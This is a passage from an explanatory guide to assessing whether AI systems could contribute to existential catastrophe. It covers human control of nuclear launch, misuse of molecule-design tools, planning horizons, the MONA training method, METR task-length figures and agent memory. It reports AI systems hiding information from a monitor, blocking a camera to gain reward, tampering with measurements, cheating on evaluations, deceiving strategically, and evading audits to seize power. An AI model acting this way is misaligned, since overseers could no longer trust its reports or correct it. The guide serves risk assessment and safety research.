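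In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent doesn't mention nuclear launch specifically. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the day the two leaders met, they and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration doesn't mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

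On 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Many governments evidently accept the principle, but none of these texts describes how one country could check what another has connected to its missiles.

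### Tools that design molecules and viruses

A scientific design tool may be unable to act on the world directly. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its predictions have no effect until a person uses them. The danger then is misuse, which Grey and Segerie define as people deliberately deploying AI to cause harm.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how a small drug-discovery company explored how its software could be misused. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was not tested.

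In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Most of the designs they tried failed, but sixteen produced working viruses in the laboratory. Such viruses don't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics can no longer cure.

For existential risk, the second result matters more, even though the first sounds more sinister. A toxic chemical can't copy itself, so an attacker who wanted to poison the world would need industrial quantities and a way to deliver them. With a virus that spread among people, a very small release might be enough. Even then, a great deal separates a design from a global catastrophe:

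- The design has to work as predicted.
- Somebody has to make it, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders if they check them.
- It has to work in people, outside the controlled conditions of a laboratory.
- It has to spread around the world before health authorities can contain it.
- Isolation, treatment and vaccines all have to fail on a very large scale.
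- The survivors, including those in remote places, have to be unable to recover.

A narrow design tool helps mainly with the first of these obstacles, though an extremely effective design could make some of the later ones easier to overcome. Design tools have improved since 2025, so an assessor should treat the two demonstrations as a minimum and test the particular tool. A more general assistant could also help an attacker past other obstacles, which is one reason breadth has a separate step.

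### When a person supplies the plan

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. One reply is that a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness. In a variant of the paperclip story, the machine carries out tasks superbly but has no strategy of its own. Its human owner uses it to gain power, giving it step-by-step plans, making the decisions that need judgment and hiding its work from everyone else. If the owner ends up ruling permanently, the rest of humanity has lost control of its future even though the machine had no goals.

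Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent on a much smaller scale. The worm had no agency, and people spent years planning the attack. If AI systems become capable enough for this kind of use before they can plan well by themselves, the danger could arrive earlier than arguments about autonomous agents suggest.

A defender of Carlsmith can answer that the owner and the machine together still have all three properties, with the owner doing the planning. That seems right, but who does the planning matters in practice. People who plot have to communicate and acquire resources, which police and intelligence agencies can look for. Autonomous systems also aren't limited by how many one person can direct at once.

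The reply refutes the claim that an AI system must do its own planning to contribute to an existential catastrophe, but is much less convincing about narrow systems. One of its examples is a machine that excels at cyber operations, social manipulation and strategic analysis. Those abilities are broad, and strategic analysis is close to the planning the machine supposedly lacks.

The claim that the outcome would be permanent also needs more support. Dictators die and their allies turn on them, so a permanent regime would need some way to outlive its founder. Automated surveillance and enforcement might provide one, but that is a further claim about the system's capabilities, and it needs its own evidence.

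### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to a different step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. In their view, greater capability doesn't automatically bring power, because people and institutions decide what a system may affect and normally want it to work reliably in low-stakes uses before they trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put much of their hope in limiting and monitoring what AI systems can do once deployed. Against misuse, they rely mainly on defences outside the model, because they doubt that anyone can build a useful model that can't be misused.

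The distinction explains why a float switch at a dam can matter more than a brilliant mathematics program that isn't connected to anything. It is also of practical use to an assessor, because an operator can often remove a permission long before anyone understands the model's reasoning.

It is less reassuring where institutions hand over power without a realistic test. Nobody could test Perimeter, or a modern replacement, in a real nuclear war. Some capabilities also let a system gain access without an institution granting it. Claude Mythos, for example, can break into computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use AI too, to find and fix weaknesses first. That may hold for society as a whole, but an assessor can't infer from it that the networks around a particular system are secure.

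### The system, the weapon or the user

Someone could still object that none of these narrow systems is itself the existential risk, because in one case the missiles would kill people and in the other a person with a laboratory would be responsible.

An assessor can estimate how much of the danger comes from the system by imagining something cruder in its place. If a clerk with a telephone followed Perimeter's rule, nearly all of the danger would remain, but without the missiles the rule would be harmless. So most of the risk comes from the arsenal and the decision to connect it to such a rule. For a design tool, the assessor imagines the same attacker using a library and ordinary laboratory software instead. If the attacker would then fail, the tool contributes meaningfully to the danger, even though the intention is entirely human.

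The contribution is a difference between two probabilities:

system's contribution = P(E with the system) − P(E without it)

E is again an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a nuclear arsenal carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of E and that automating the launch raises it to 1.2 in 1,000. These figures are also invented. The automation then adds a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. That would be an appalling risk to accept from one piece of equipment, but removing the automation would still leave five-sixths of the total.

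For a narrow system like this, an assessor should record a possible existential contribution through access and leave the question of takeover to the steps on what the system can do for itself. The two kinds of narrow system also need different remedies. A launch controller contributes nothing to the risk while it is disconnected. Nobody can disconnect a design tool that people have already downloaded, so protection depends on suppliers, laboratories and health services preventing a design from leading to an epidemic.

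## Step 3: Test for planning and for how far ahead it looks

A launch controller or a molecule-design tool cannot take over anything by itself, because people do the planning. Whether a system could work towards power on its own depends on whether it plans, meaning that it chooses actions for their predicted results. It also depends on the system's planning horizon, which is how far ahead the results that guide its choices extend. A chess program may plan only to the end of the game, while a program that manages a pension fund may plan decades ahead.

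### A controller and a planner

The output of a simple feedback controller is a fixed function of the present error. For a heater with adjustable power, the rule might be:

u = K × (target temperature − measured temperature)

Here u is the heater's power and K is a constant that an engineer sets. If K is 0.5 kilowatts per degree and the room is 2 degrees too cold, the heater runs at 1 kilowatt. An on–off thermostat is simpler, while many industrial controllers also add up past errors and track how fast the error is changing. None of them predicts the room's temperature in an hour or compares possible courses of action.

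A planner does both. Its model predicts what each action would lead to, and it uses those predictions to compare whole sequences of actions:

choose the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T that maximise r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + … + g^T·r_T

Each r is the reward, or score, the model predicts for one step. T is the last step the planner considers. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

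Suppose electricity costs 10 pence a unit at night and 30 pence in the morning. Warming a house at seven o'clock takes 6 units and costs £1.80. Warming it at four takes 8 units, because some of the heat leaks away, but costs only 80 pence. The thermostat does nothing at four because the house is already at its night-time setting. A planner with a decent model of the house and the prices would switch the heating on anyway.

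Control engineers have used planners like this for decades, under the name model predictive control. The program predicts how a plant will behave over the next few minutes or hours, picks the best sequence of adjustments, makes the first one, and repeats the process with fresh measurements. Finding that a control system plans is therefore not alarming in itself. If its model contains only temperatures, pressures and flows, it can't represent a plan involving anything else.

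### Sorting real systems

Carlsmith stresses planning rather than goals because people readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food but are less inclined to say it is planning to. On Carlsmith's definition, MuZero plans, and so does AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi. Carlsmith also includes various self-driving cars, with less confidence. Thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and forest fires don't qualify. A forest fire brings about the same outcome in a wide range of conditions and gets past many obstacles, but it doesn't plan because it has no model of where it is going.

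A system meets the definition, whatever algorithm it uses, if it comes close enough to choosing actions by their predicted results that an observer can forecast its behaviour on that assumption. A system that only answers questions can qualify if it picks answers for their effects. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify on that evidence alone, because the plan isn't guiding the model's own actions. In 2021 Carlsmith was unsure whether the definition covered GPT-3, an early large language model, or AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Today's language-model agents are easier to classify because they carry out long computer tasks and change their approach when a step fails.

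In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes a spectrum of systems that all have the same goal, keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and then one that also operates the windows intelligently. The system at the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to maintain the temperature, whether by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture or building a mining empire. Grace suggests that humans may not be very far along this spectrum, and that it may have several dimensions.

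Grace calls systems between the extremes weak pseudo-agents. One example is a robot that runs on a huge number of if–then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without looking for a new way to do it.

An assessor can tell such a robot from a planner by changing the situation in a way its designers didn't foresee, since a large enough set of rules will cover all the familiar obstacles. If someone blocks the hallway with a sofa, the rule-follower keeps walking into it, while a planner goes round through the garden without retraining. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a planner may fail if its model doesn't include the garden.

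### How planning could lead to power-seeking

Carlsmith's central hypothesis is about capable planners with strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent what power would do for their plans (Step 6 covers strategic awareness along with breadth). If such a system pursues a bad objective in some situations, Carlsmith expects that by default it will also seek power in some situations. It doesn't have to value power for its own sake. Unlike a thermostat, it compares possible plans, and those that keep it running, protect its objective from changes, improve its abilities or gain resources will often score well because they make later success more likely.

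Carlsmith gives an early example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked away ramps that were useful only to the seekers. This shows that controlling resources can help agents earn reward even when nobody rewards that control directly. The example is weaker evidence about planning, since Carlsmith finds it unclear how much planning the agents did, and the experimenters weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

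Planning with a bad objective doesn't always lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a program that manages an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it is supposed to serve, which could kill people in the other town. But if the program never considers breaking into other computers or resisting its operators, they can take it offline. Such a planner is possible, and ordinary training might produce one, because developers will penalise any grab for power they notice. Carlsmith worries, however, that a planner that understands power would have to keep rejecting plans it could tell would work.

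An AI system's restraint when power is hard to get is weak evidence about what it would do when power is easy to get. Most people plan but don't try to seize power, and Carlsmith argues that this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Grace doubts the hypothesis for a different reason. A system might forecast markets and plan strategies to make Walmart profitable without ever trying to control the world, because it behaves like a person doing that job. Only a system that consistently takes every effective opportunity has the general incentive to take control of everything. Grace adds that businesses may not want such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.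 Carlsmith accepts that the abstractions in this part of the argument are among the most likely to mislead.

It therefore matters how consistently a system pursues an outcome when conditions change. Getting around a single obstacle, such as a sofa, is no cause for concern. A system is much closer to the one in Carlsmith's argument if it gets around every obstacle, including those its operators put there on purpose.

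### What the horizon changes

Gaining power usually costs something at first and pays off later. Suppose that acquiring some resource costs a planner 5 units of reward now and yields 1 unit per step forever, starting at step 20. The yields are worth g²⁰ + g²¹ + g²² and so on, which adds up to g²⁰/(1 − g), so the net gain is:

g²⁰/(1 − g) − 5

With g = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for 12% of its value, and the plan loses about 3.8. With g = 0.99, the same reward counts for 82% of its value, and the plan gains about 77. The plan breaks even at roughly g = 0.94. The two planners don't have to differ in any other way, including in their goals or intelligence.

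A deadline can have the same effect as discounting. The last two rows of this table count all rewards equally but stop counting when the task ends:

| Planner | Yields begin | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9 | step 20 | −3.8 |
| g = 0.99 | step 20 | +77 |
| g = 0.9 | step 2 | +3.1 |
| No discounting, task ends after step 20 | step 20 | −4 |
| No discounting, task ends after step 100 | step 20 | +76 |

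The third row shows the limits of relying on a short horizon. A more capable system might make the resource useful by step 2, so that even the impatient planner gains from it. Carlsmith warns that how short a horizon must be to be safe depends on how much a system can do in that time.

To interpret a discount factor, the assessor also needs to know how long a step lasts. With g = 0.99, rewards within about the first hundred steps account for most of the total. A hundred steps take under two minutes if the system acts once a second, and more than three months if it acts once a day.

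Carlsmith argues that long horizons are more dangerous because a system has more time to gain and use power that people aren't offering it, and because it can have reason to make a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until people deploy it. A planner with a short horizon has less reason to wait for an opportunity or to hold on to power once its task is finished.

### The case against building long-term planners

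Michael Cohen and four co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in *Science* in 2024 that long-term planning is what makes an advanced AI agent especially dangerous. They first consider an agent built to maximise a reward that people control and may withhold. If the agent plans far enough ahead and has the opportunity, it can get more reward by taking control of the reward away from those people. They extend the argument to long-term planners in general, because people could also obstruct those agents' goals.

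"Regulating advanced artificial agents" (Cohen et al., 2024) concludes that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable planner, because its foresight gives it a reason to hide what it would do. The paper therefore proposes forbidding developers from building such systems and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. This theoretical argument about incentives applies to agents that plan over long periods much better than people do. It doesn't establish how close any existing model is to that level.

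Grace agrees that this kind of danger requires long-term goals. For example, someone who cares mainly about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time raising money for chess research. But Grace is more hopeful, because people plan years ahead and rarely a hundred years ahead, so there may be little economic demand for AI systems with very long-term goals.

Carlsmith expects more demand, since people will want to automate running factories and companies, managing scientific experiments and pursuing political aims. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a takeover needn't take a century to benefit an agent. An agent with a five-year business objective would already plan far enough ahead for gaining power early to be worthwhile.

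### How much long-term planning would help an AI system

One reply to the case against long-term planners is that an AI system with long-term goals would face humans who have excellent AI tools for short-term work, such as writing software or designing products, where people can judge the result soon after they get it. The fair comparison is therefore between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and a company staffed entirely by AI, including its chief executive. The all-AI company has an advantage only if AI is much better than humans at strategy.

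Greater intelligence may not give an AI much advantage in long-term strategy. Companies and countries operate in partly chaotic conditions, where small unknowns grow until nobody can predict the outcome, however intelligent they are. People also don't seem to choose their leaders mainly for raw intellect, as one might expect if it made a great difference to strategy.

Grace reaches a similar view by comparing an AI agent with a person who has an equally good AI tool. Using a tool takes time, so the agent has the advantage where speed matters and might dominate fast negotiations or a rapidly changing conflict. The delay hardly matters for a large one-off decision, such as choosing a mortgage, where a person has time to use a calculator. Grace also mentions other possible advantages for agents, including that every part of their work can take the final goal into account.

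The evidence from leadership is weaker than it seems. If charisma, luck and connections also matter, the people who become leaders will not be the cleverest available, even if intelligence helps a great deal. Chaos makes events hard to predict, but it doesn't prevent anyone from accumulating resources. For example, a general who can't forecast next year's battles can still be sure that a larger army will help.

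A more serious problem is that an AI system may not need to plan better than people over the long term. If it were far better than people at breaking into computers, it could use that skill in a simple short-term plan. The comparison also assumes that the short-term tools keep acting in their users' interests, which depends on how developers train them.

Suppose a company trains an AI to write code by running the code and rewarding good results. The AI doesn't understand long-term business strategy, but it learns that tampering with the measurements raises its score. The company discovers this a week later and starts waiting a month before judging the code. The AI then learns tampering that takes more than a month to discover, so the company waits longer still. Each correction rewards the AI for effects further in the future, so its planning horizon gradually lengthens, even though training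 began with short-term goals. If many companies did this at once, they might come to depend on systems whose tampering they could no longer detect.

The company could avoid this by having people judge whether the code looks sensible, without waiting to see what it does. But that may produce worse software, and competitors that judged by results might pull ahead. Nobody has shown how large that disadvantage would be across a whole economy. The scenario weakens the claim that an AI system needs a long horizon from the start to be dangerous, but it also supports the idea that horizons matter, because the problem grows as they lengthen.

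### Limiting the horizon in training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and strengthening those that lead to reward. Ordinarily, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so the system can learn to set something up now and benefit from it afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that removes this credit. The method strengthens or weakens each action based only on its immediate score, which is the same as setting g to 0.

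A system that learned only from immediate results would be of little use for long tasks, so an overseer adds a second score for how promising each action looks:

training reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only when the overseer can see why they would help. The overseer has to judge each action before seeing its results.

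The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored high in training, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score but wrote better code.

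In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the tone of the summary. Given identical finances, it described an English applicant's income more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's. The MONA model scored about as high as it could have without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

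The first model used the hidden code even in a run where the researchers had accidentally set the monitor to reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The penalty therefore may not have caused the model to use the code. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third experiment is the clearest test of the horizon. An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. By using one box to block the camera, the agent could push in both and collect a second reward. The second box earned 1 point and each extra step subtracted only 0.01, so an agent that counted later rewards gained by taking the detour. Agents with a longer optimisation horizon learned to block the camera, while the fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box as intended.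 With less accurate guidance from the overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the task properly without cheating.

MONA has several limits as a safeguard:

- It doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single action, such as telling the overseer something flattering and false.
- It removes a training incentive for long-term schemes, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has no long-term goals. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs from training on one word at a time.
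- It stops working if the overseer judges actions by their results. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of a model did next, the hidden code for nationality came back.
- It gives up good strategies that people can't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

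Because of that drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. Two of their three experiments had only two steps, and the third used a toy world, so they show that the mechanism works but not that it would work for an agent running a company. The useful evidence for an assessor is in the training records. If developers rewarded a system for results that came many steps later, they gave it an incentive to learn long-term schemes, however they describe the product's purpose.

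### What the newest task-length measurements show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes what may be the best-known figures on how well AI systems handle long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time people typically need to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

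METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each model on the same set. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

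In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The figure for the model released two and a half months earlier was about 5 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

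By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June METR couldn't give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success.

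METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in their title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still rated "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

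Gaining power would be this kind of open-ended task, with no automatic way to check whether the strategy was working. Current models' weak judgment is therefore somewhat reassuring, but their judgment seems to be improving.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,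 although both are tenfold increases.

### Task length is not the horizon of a system's goals

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can act by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A 12-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a model plans 12 hours ahead. Nor does the figure measure the total amount of work, so solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task.

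A system's planning horizon is how far into the future consequences still affect its choices, and it is separate from the system's ability. An irrigation program for an orchard might choose today's watering for its effect on the trees in thirty years, yet be unable to complete a one-minute programming task. A coding agent might complete a task that would take a person two weeks, yet place no value on anything that happens after its user accepts the code.

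The two are still connected. A long task of METR's kind, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals a new fault, requires choosing early steps for the sake of later ones, so a model that can finish it can probably plan at least to the end of the task. Carlsmith also expects training on tasks with many steps to produce longer-term goals by default. Greater ability makes a given horizon more dangerous, as in the table, where the impatient planner gained once the resource's benefits came sooner.

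An assessor can test the horizon more directly by offering the system a choice between 1 point now and 2 points later, then increasing the delay until it takes the 1 point. A planner with g = 0.9 should wait up to 6 steps for the 2 points, and one with g = 0.99 up to 68. The result applies only to the kind of reward in the test. If Cohen and his co-authors are right, a capable long-term planner might also conceal its patience, so a test showing that the system looks far ahead is more reliable than one showing that it doesn't.

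No single test can show how far ahead an instruction-following agent looks, because the user may set the horizon. The same model can have an objective that ends in ten minutes when asked to fix a spreadsheet and one that never ends when asked to keep a company profitable. The assessor should judge the agent by the longest-running objective its users can give it.

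## Step 4: Find out what the system can remember

An agent that manages a company for years needs memory to continue on Tuesday what it began on Monday. Engineers use the word "memory" for very different things, from a single number in a heating controller to a record of everything an agent has done.

### Four kinds of memory

The adjustable heater in Step 3, which ran at 0.5 kilowatts for each degree that the room was too cold, had no memory. This causes a problem in winter. On a day when the house loses 1 kilowatt of heat at 18 degrees, a shortfall of 2 degrees produces exactly 1 kilowatt, so the temperature settles there and never reaches 20. Engineers solve this by adding a second term:

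heater power = K × present error + k × running total of past errors

While the room is below its target, the total keeps growing and raises the power until the error disappears. Åström and Hägglund (2019) explain that a controller with this term reaches the correct value whenever the process can settle.

The running total stores information about the past, but it is useless for strategy. A room that is 1 degree too cold for ten hours leaves the same total as one that is 5 degrees too cold for two. The controller can't tell whether someone opened a window or an engineer disconnected the heater, and it can't look up what happened last time. When this kind of memory fails, it usually causes an overshoot. If a window stays open all weekend, the total may grow so large that the heater overheats the room once someone shuts the window.

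A language model's context window is the text it can use at once, including the user's request, its earlier replies and any documents it has opened. Within one session, the window can hold a detailed plan and a record of every step so far. A larger window improves recall during the session, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't create lasting memory, because nothing automatically carries its contents into the next session.

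Many agents have a store of notes, files or transcripts outside the context window. When a new request arrives, a program searches the store and copies the relevant passages into the context window, or the agent opens the files itself. The agent can then act in September on something a customer told it in March.

Finally, developers can train the model further on what happened during its use. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a company that does this every few days using recent conversations and code. The new information is then spread through the model's internal numbers, with no separate record that anyone can read or delete.

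| Kind of memory | What it keeps | How long it lasts | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | One number | Until someone resets it | Correcting a persistent error |
| Context window | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Following a plan within one session |
| Retrievable records | Notes, files, transcripts | Until someone deletes them | Resuming a plan, or recalling what it told somebody, months later |
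| Further training | Changes to the model itself | Until developers restore an earlier copy | New skills, beliefs and habits |

### What a record of events makes easier

Retrievable records come closest to human episodic memory. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, distinguishes episodic memory, such as remembering a trip to Paris, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Some psychologists think only humans have episodic memory, because it involves consciously reliving an event. DeChant asks only whether a system can put together what happened, where and when, which is a looser test that an AI system could pass. Scrub jays behave as though they can do this with the food they hide.

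DeChant worries most about deception. A system can tell a simple lie without any memory, for example by always denying that it did anything wrong. A deception that lasts for weeks is harder, because the system has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people.

Episodic memory could also improve situational awareness, which is the ability to connect general knowledge with one's own circumstances. A model may have learned from its training that companies audit AI systems. With a record of its own past, it might also learn when its operators audit it and what they check, and so avoid detection.

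The third concern is planning in several stages. People with damage to the brain regions that support episodic memory also tend to imagine the future in less detail, and some psychologists believe that people use memories to construct plans. An agent that planned this way could be hard to predict. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When someone later asks it to bake biscuits, it goes into the neighbour's flat and takes sugar, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission.

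The human evidence doesn't show that AI systems need episodic memory to plan. Chess programs plan without it, and language-model agents can complete long tasks using only their context windows. But episodic memory does seem to help these agents. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), they often choose steps that make sense on their own but lead away from the overall objective, and storing a statement of the objective reduces this drift.

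### The scratchpad experiment

DeChant cites a 2023 experiment on deception by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. They put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. The model deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning before acting, as when it didn't.

DeChant calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, but it let the model both work through the problem in writing and refer back to that writing later in the same session. The comparison can't show which of these mattered, and reasoning seems at least as likely as memory. An experiment could separate them by letting the model reason and then deleting its notes before it had to report what it had done. A second version could give it a plain log of its actions and no space to reason.

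More recent work suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the situation. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one of them, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and that person would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. They became more honest when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

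This is consistent with the GPT-4 result, because recommending honesty in a dilemma is different from admitting one's own wrongdoing. But it means the threefold increase is not a general estimate of a scratchpad's effect, and is even weaker evidence about the effect of a memory that lasts for months.

### How memory could change a system's goals

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) raises the separate concern that an AI system could start with acceptable goals and end up with others. Herd expects companies to want agents that remember. An agent without memory is like a person who can't form new memories, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the exceptions and common mistakes.

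Some of what an agent learns could change how it applies its goals. Herd compares this to a child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stored that conclusion, it would act on it in later sessions, even though nobody had changed its instructions.

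The agent would behave differently from the one that passed the tests. It may be philosophically right that its goal is the same and only its beliefs have changed, but that distinction makes little difference to an assessor.

Redwood Research adds a reason why dangerous goals in particular might spread through memory. If an agent very occasionally adopts a long-term goal that its developers wouldn't want, it has a reason to leave notes that would lead later copies to adopt the goal too, whereas a goal that ends with the task gives it no such reason. Tests before release could miss this because the goal would become common only later, as the memory filled up.

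In 2025, Herd had little evidence beyond anecdotes, such as chatbots that began to claim they were self-aware and wanted to survive. Herd also conceded that a long conversation might shift a model's stated values without any lasting memory. Redwood Research calls its own version of the argument speculative. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats the number as a rough order of magnitude. Those simulations model the change as random drift, so they give no reason to expect drift towards seeking power. Still, the argument is strong enough to justify treating test results as valid only for a limited time. A system that learns needs further tests with the memories it has built up in use.

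### When memory causes ordinary mistakes

Memory can also make an agent less safe without changing its goals. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) studies how memories of a user's private life affect unrelated professional work. In one example, an agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

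The researchers built 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The memories reflected traits such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. For each scenario, the researchers identified the settings that mattered for performance, safety, security or regulation. The degradation rate was the share of these settings that were worse than those the model chose with no memories. Across eight models, the average rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories, and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories of similar length and detail.

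These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because the researchers refined each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect came from words that the memories and the settings had in common. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

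The weakness also appears in real tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as vulnerable. Dabas and colleagues tested a sample with the same adversarial method and caused the problem in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent commits more violations, such as leaking private information, as it accumulates harmless memories. The researchers first ran an email agent on an archive from the period when the energy company Enron was approaching collapse. The number of violations rose over time, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To separate the two causes, the researchers gave agents with different amounts of accumulated memory the same set of requests. The rate of violations due to memory tended to rise as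 the memory grew.

These are ordinary safety problems by the standard of Step 1. The agent gains nothing from the mistake and doesn't try to protect the memory that caused it, so people can find the memory and delete it. They can also detect many errors before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines what the agent has retrieved, and it caught at least 97% of the violations in their tests. The harm could still be severe if the badly chosen setting controlled a drug dose or a floodgate, so the assessor needs the list of connections from Step 2.

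### Keeping memory under people's control

DeChant proposes four principles for designing episodic memory:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either by reading them or by asking questions about them.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. AI agents should not be able to edit their memories.

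The last of these protects the record from the agent. An agent rewarded for the performance it reports from memory might find it easier to change the memory than to improve its work.

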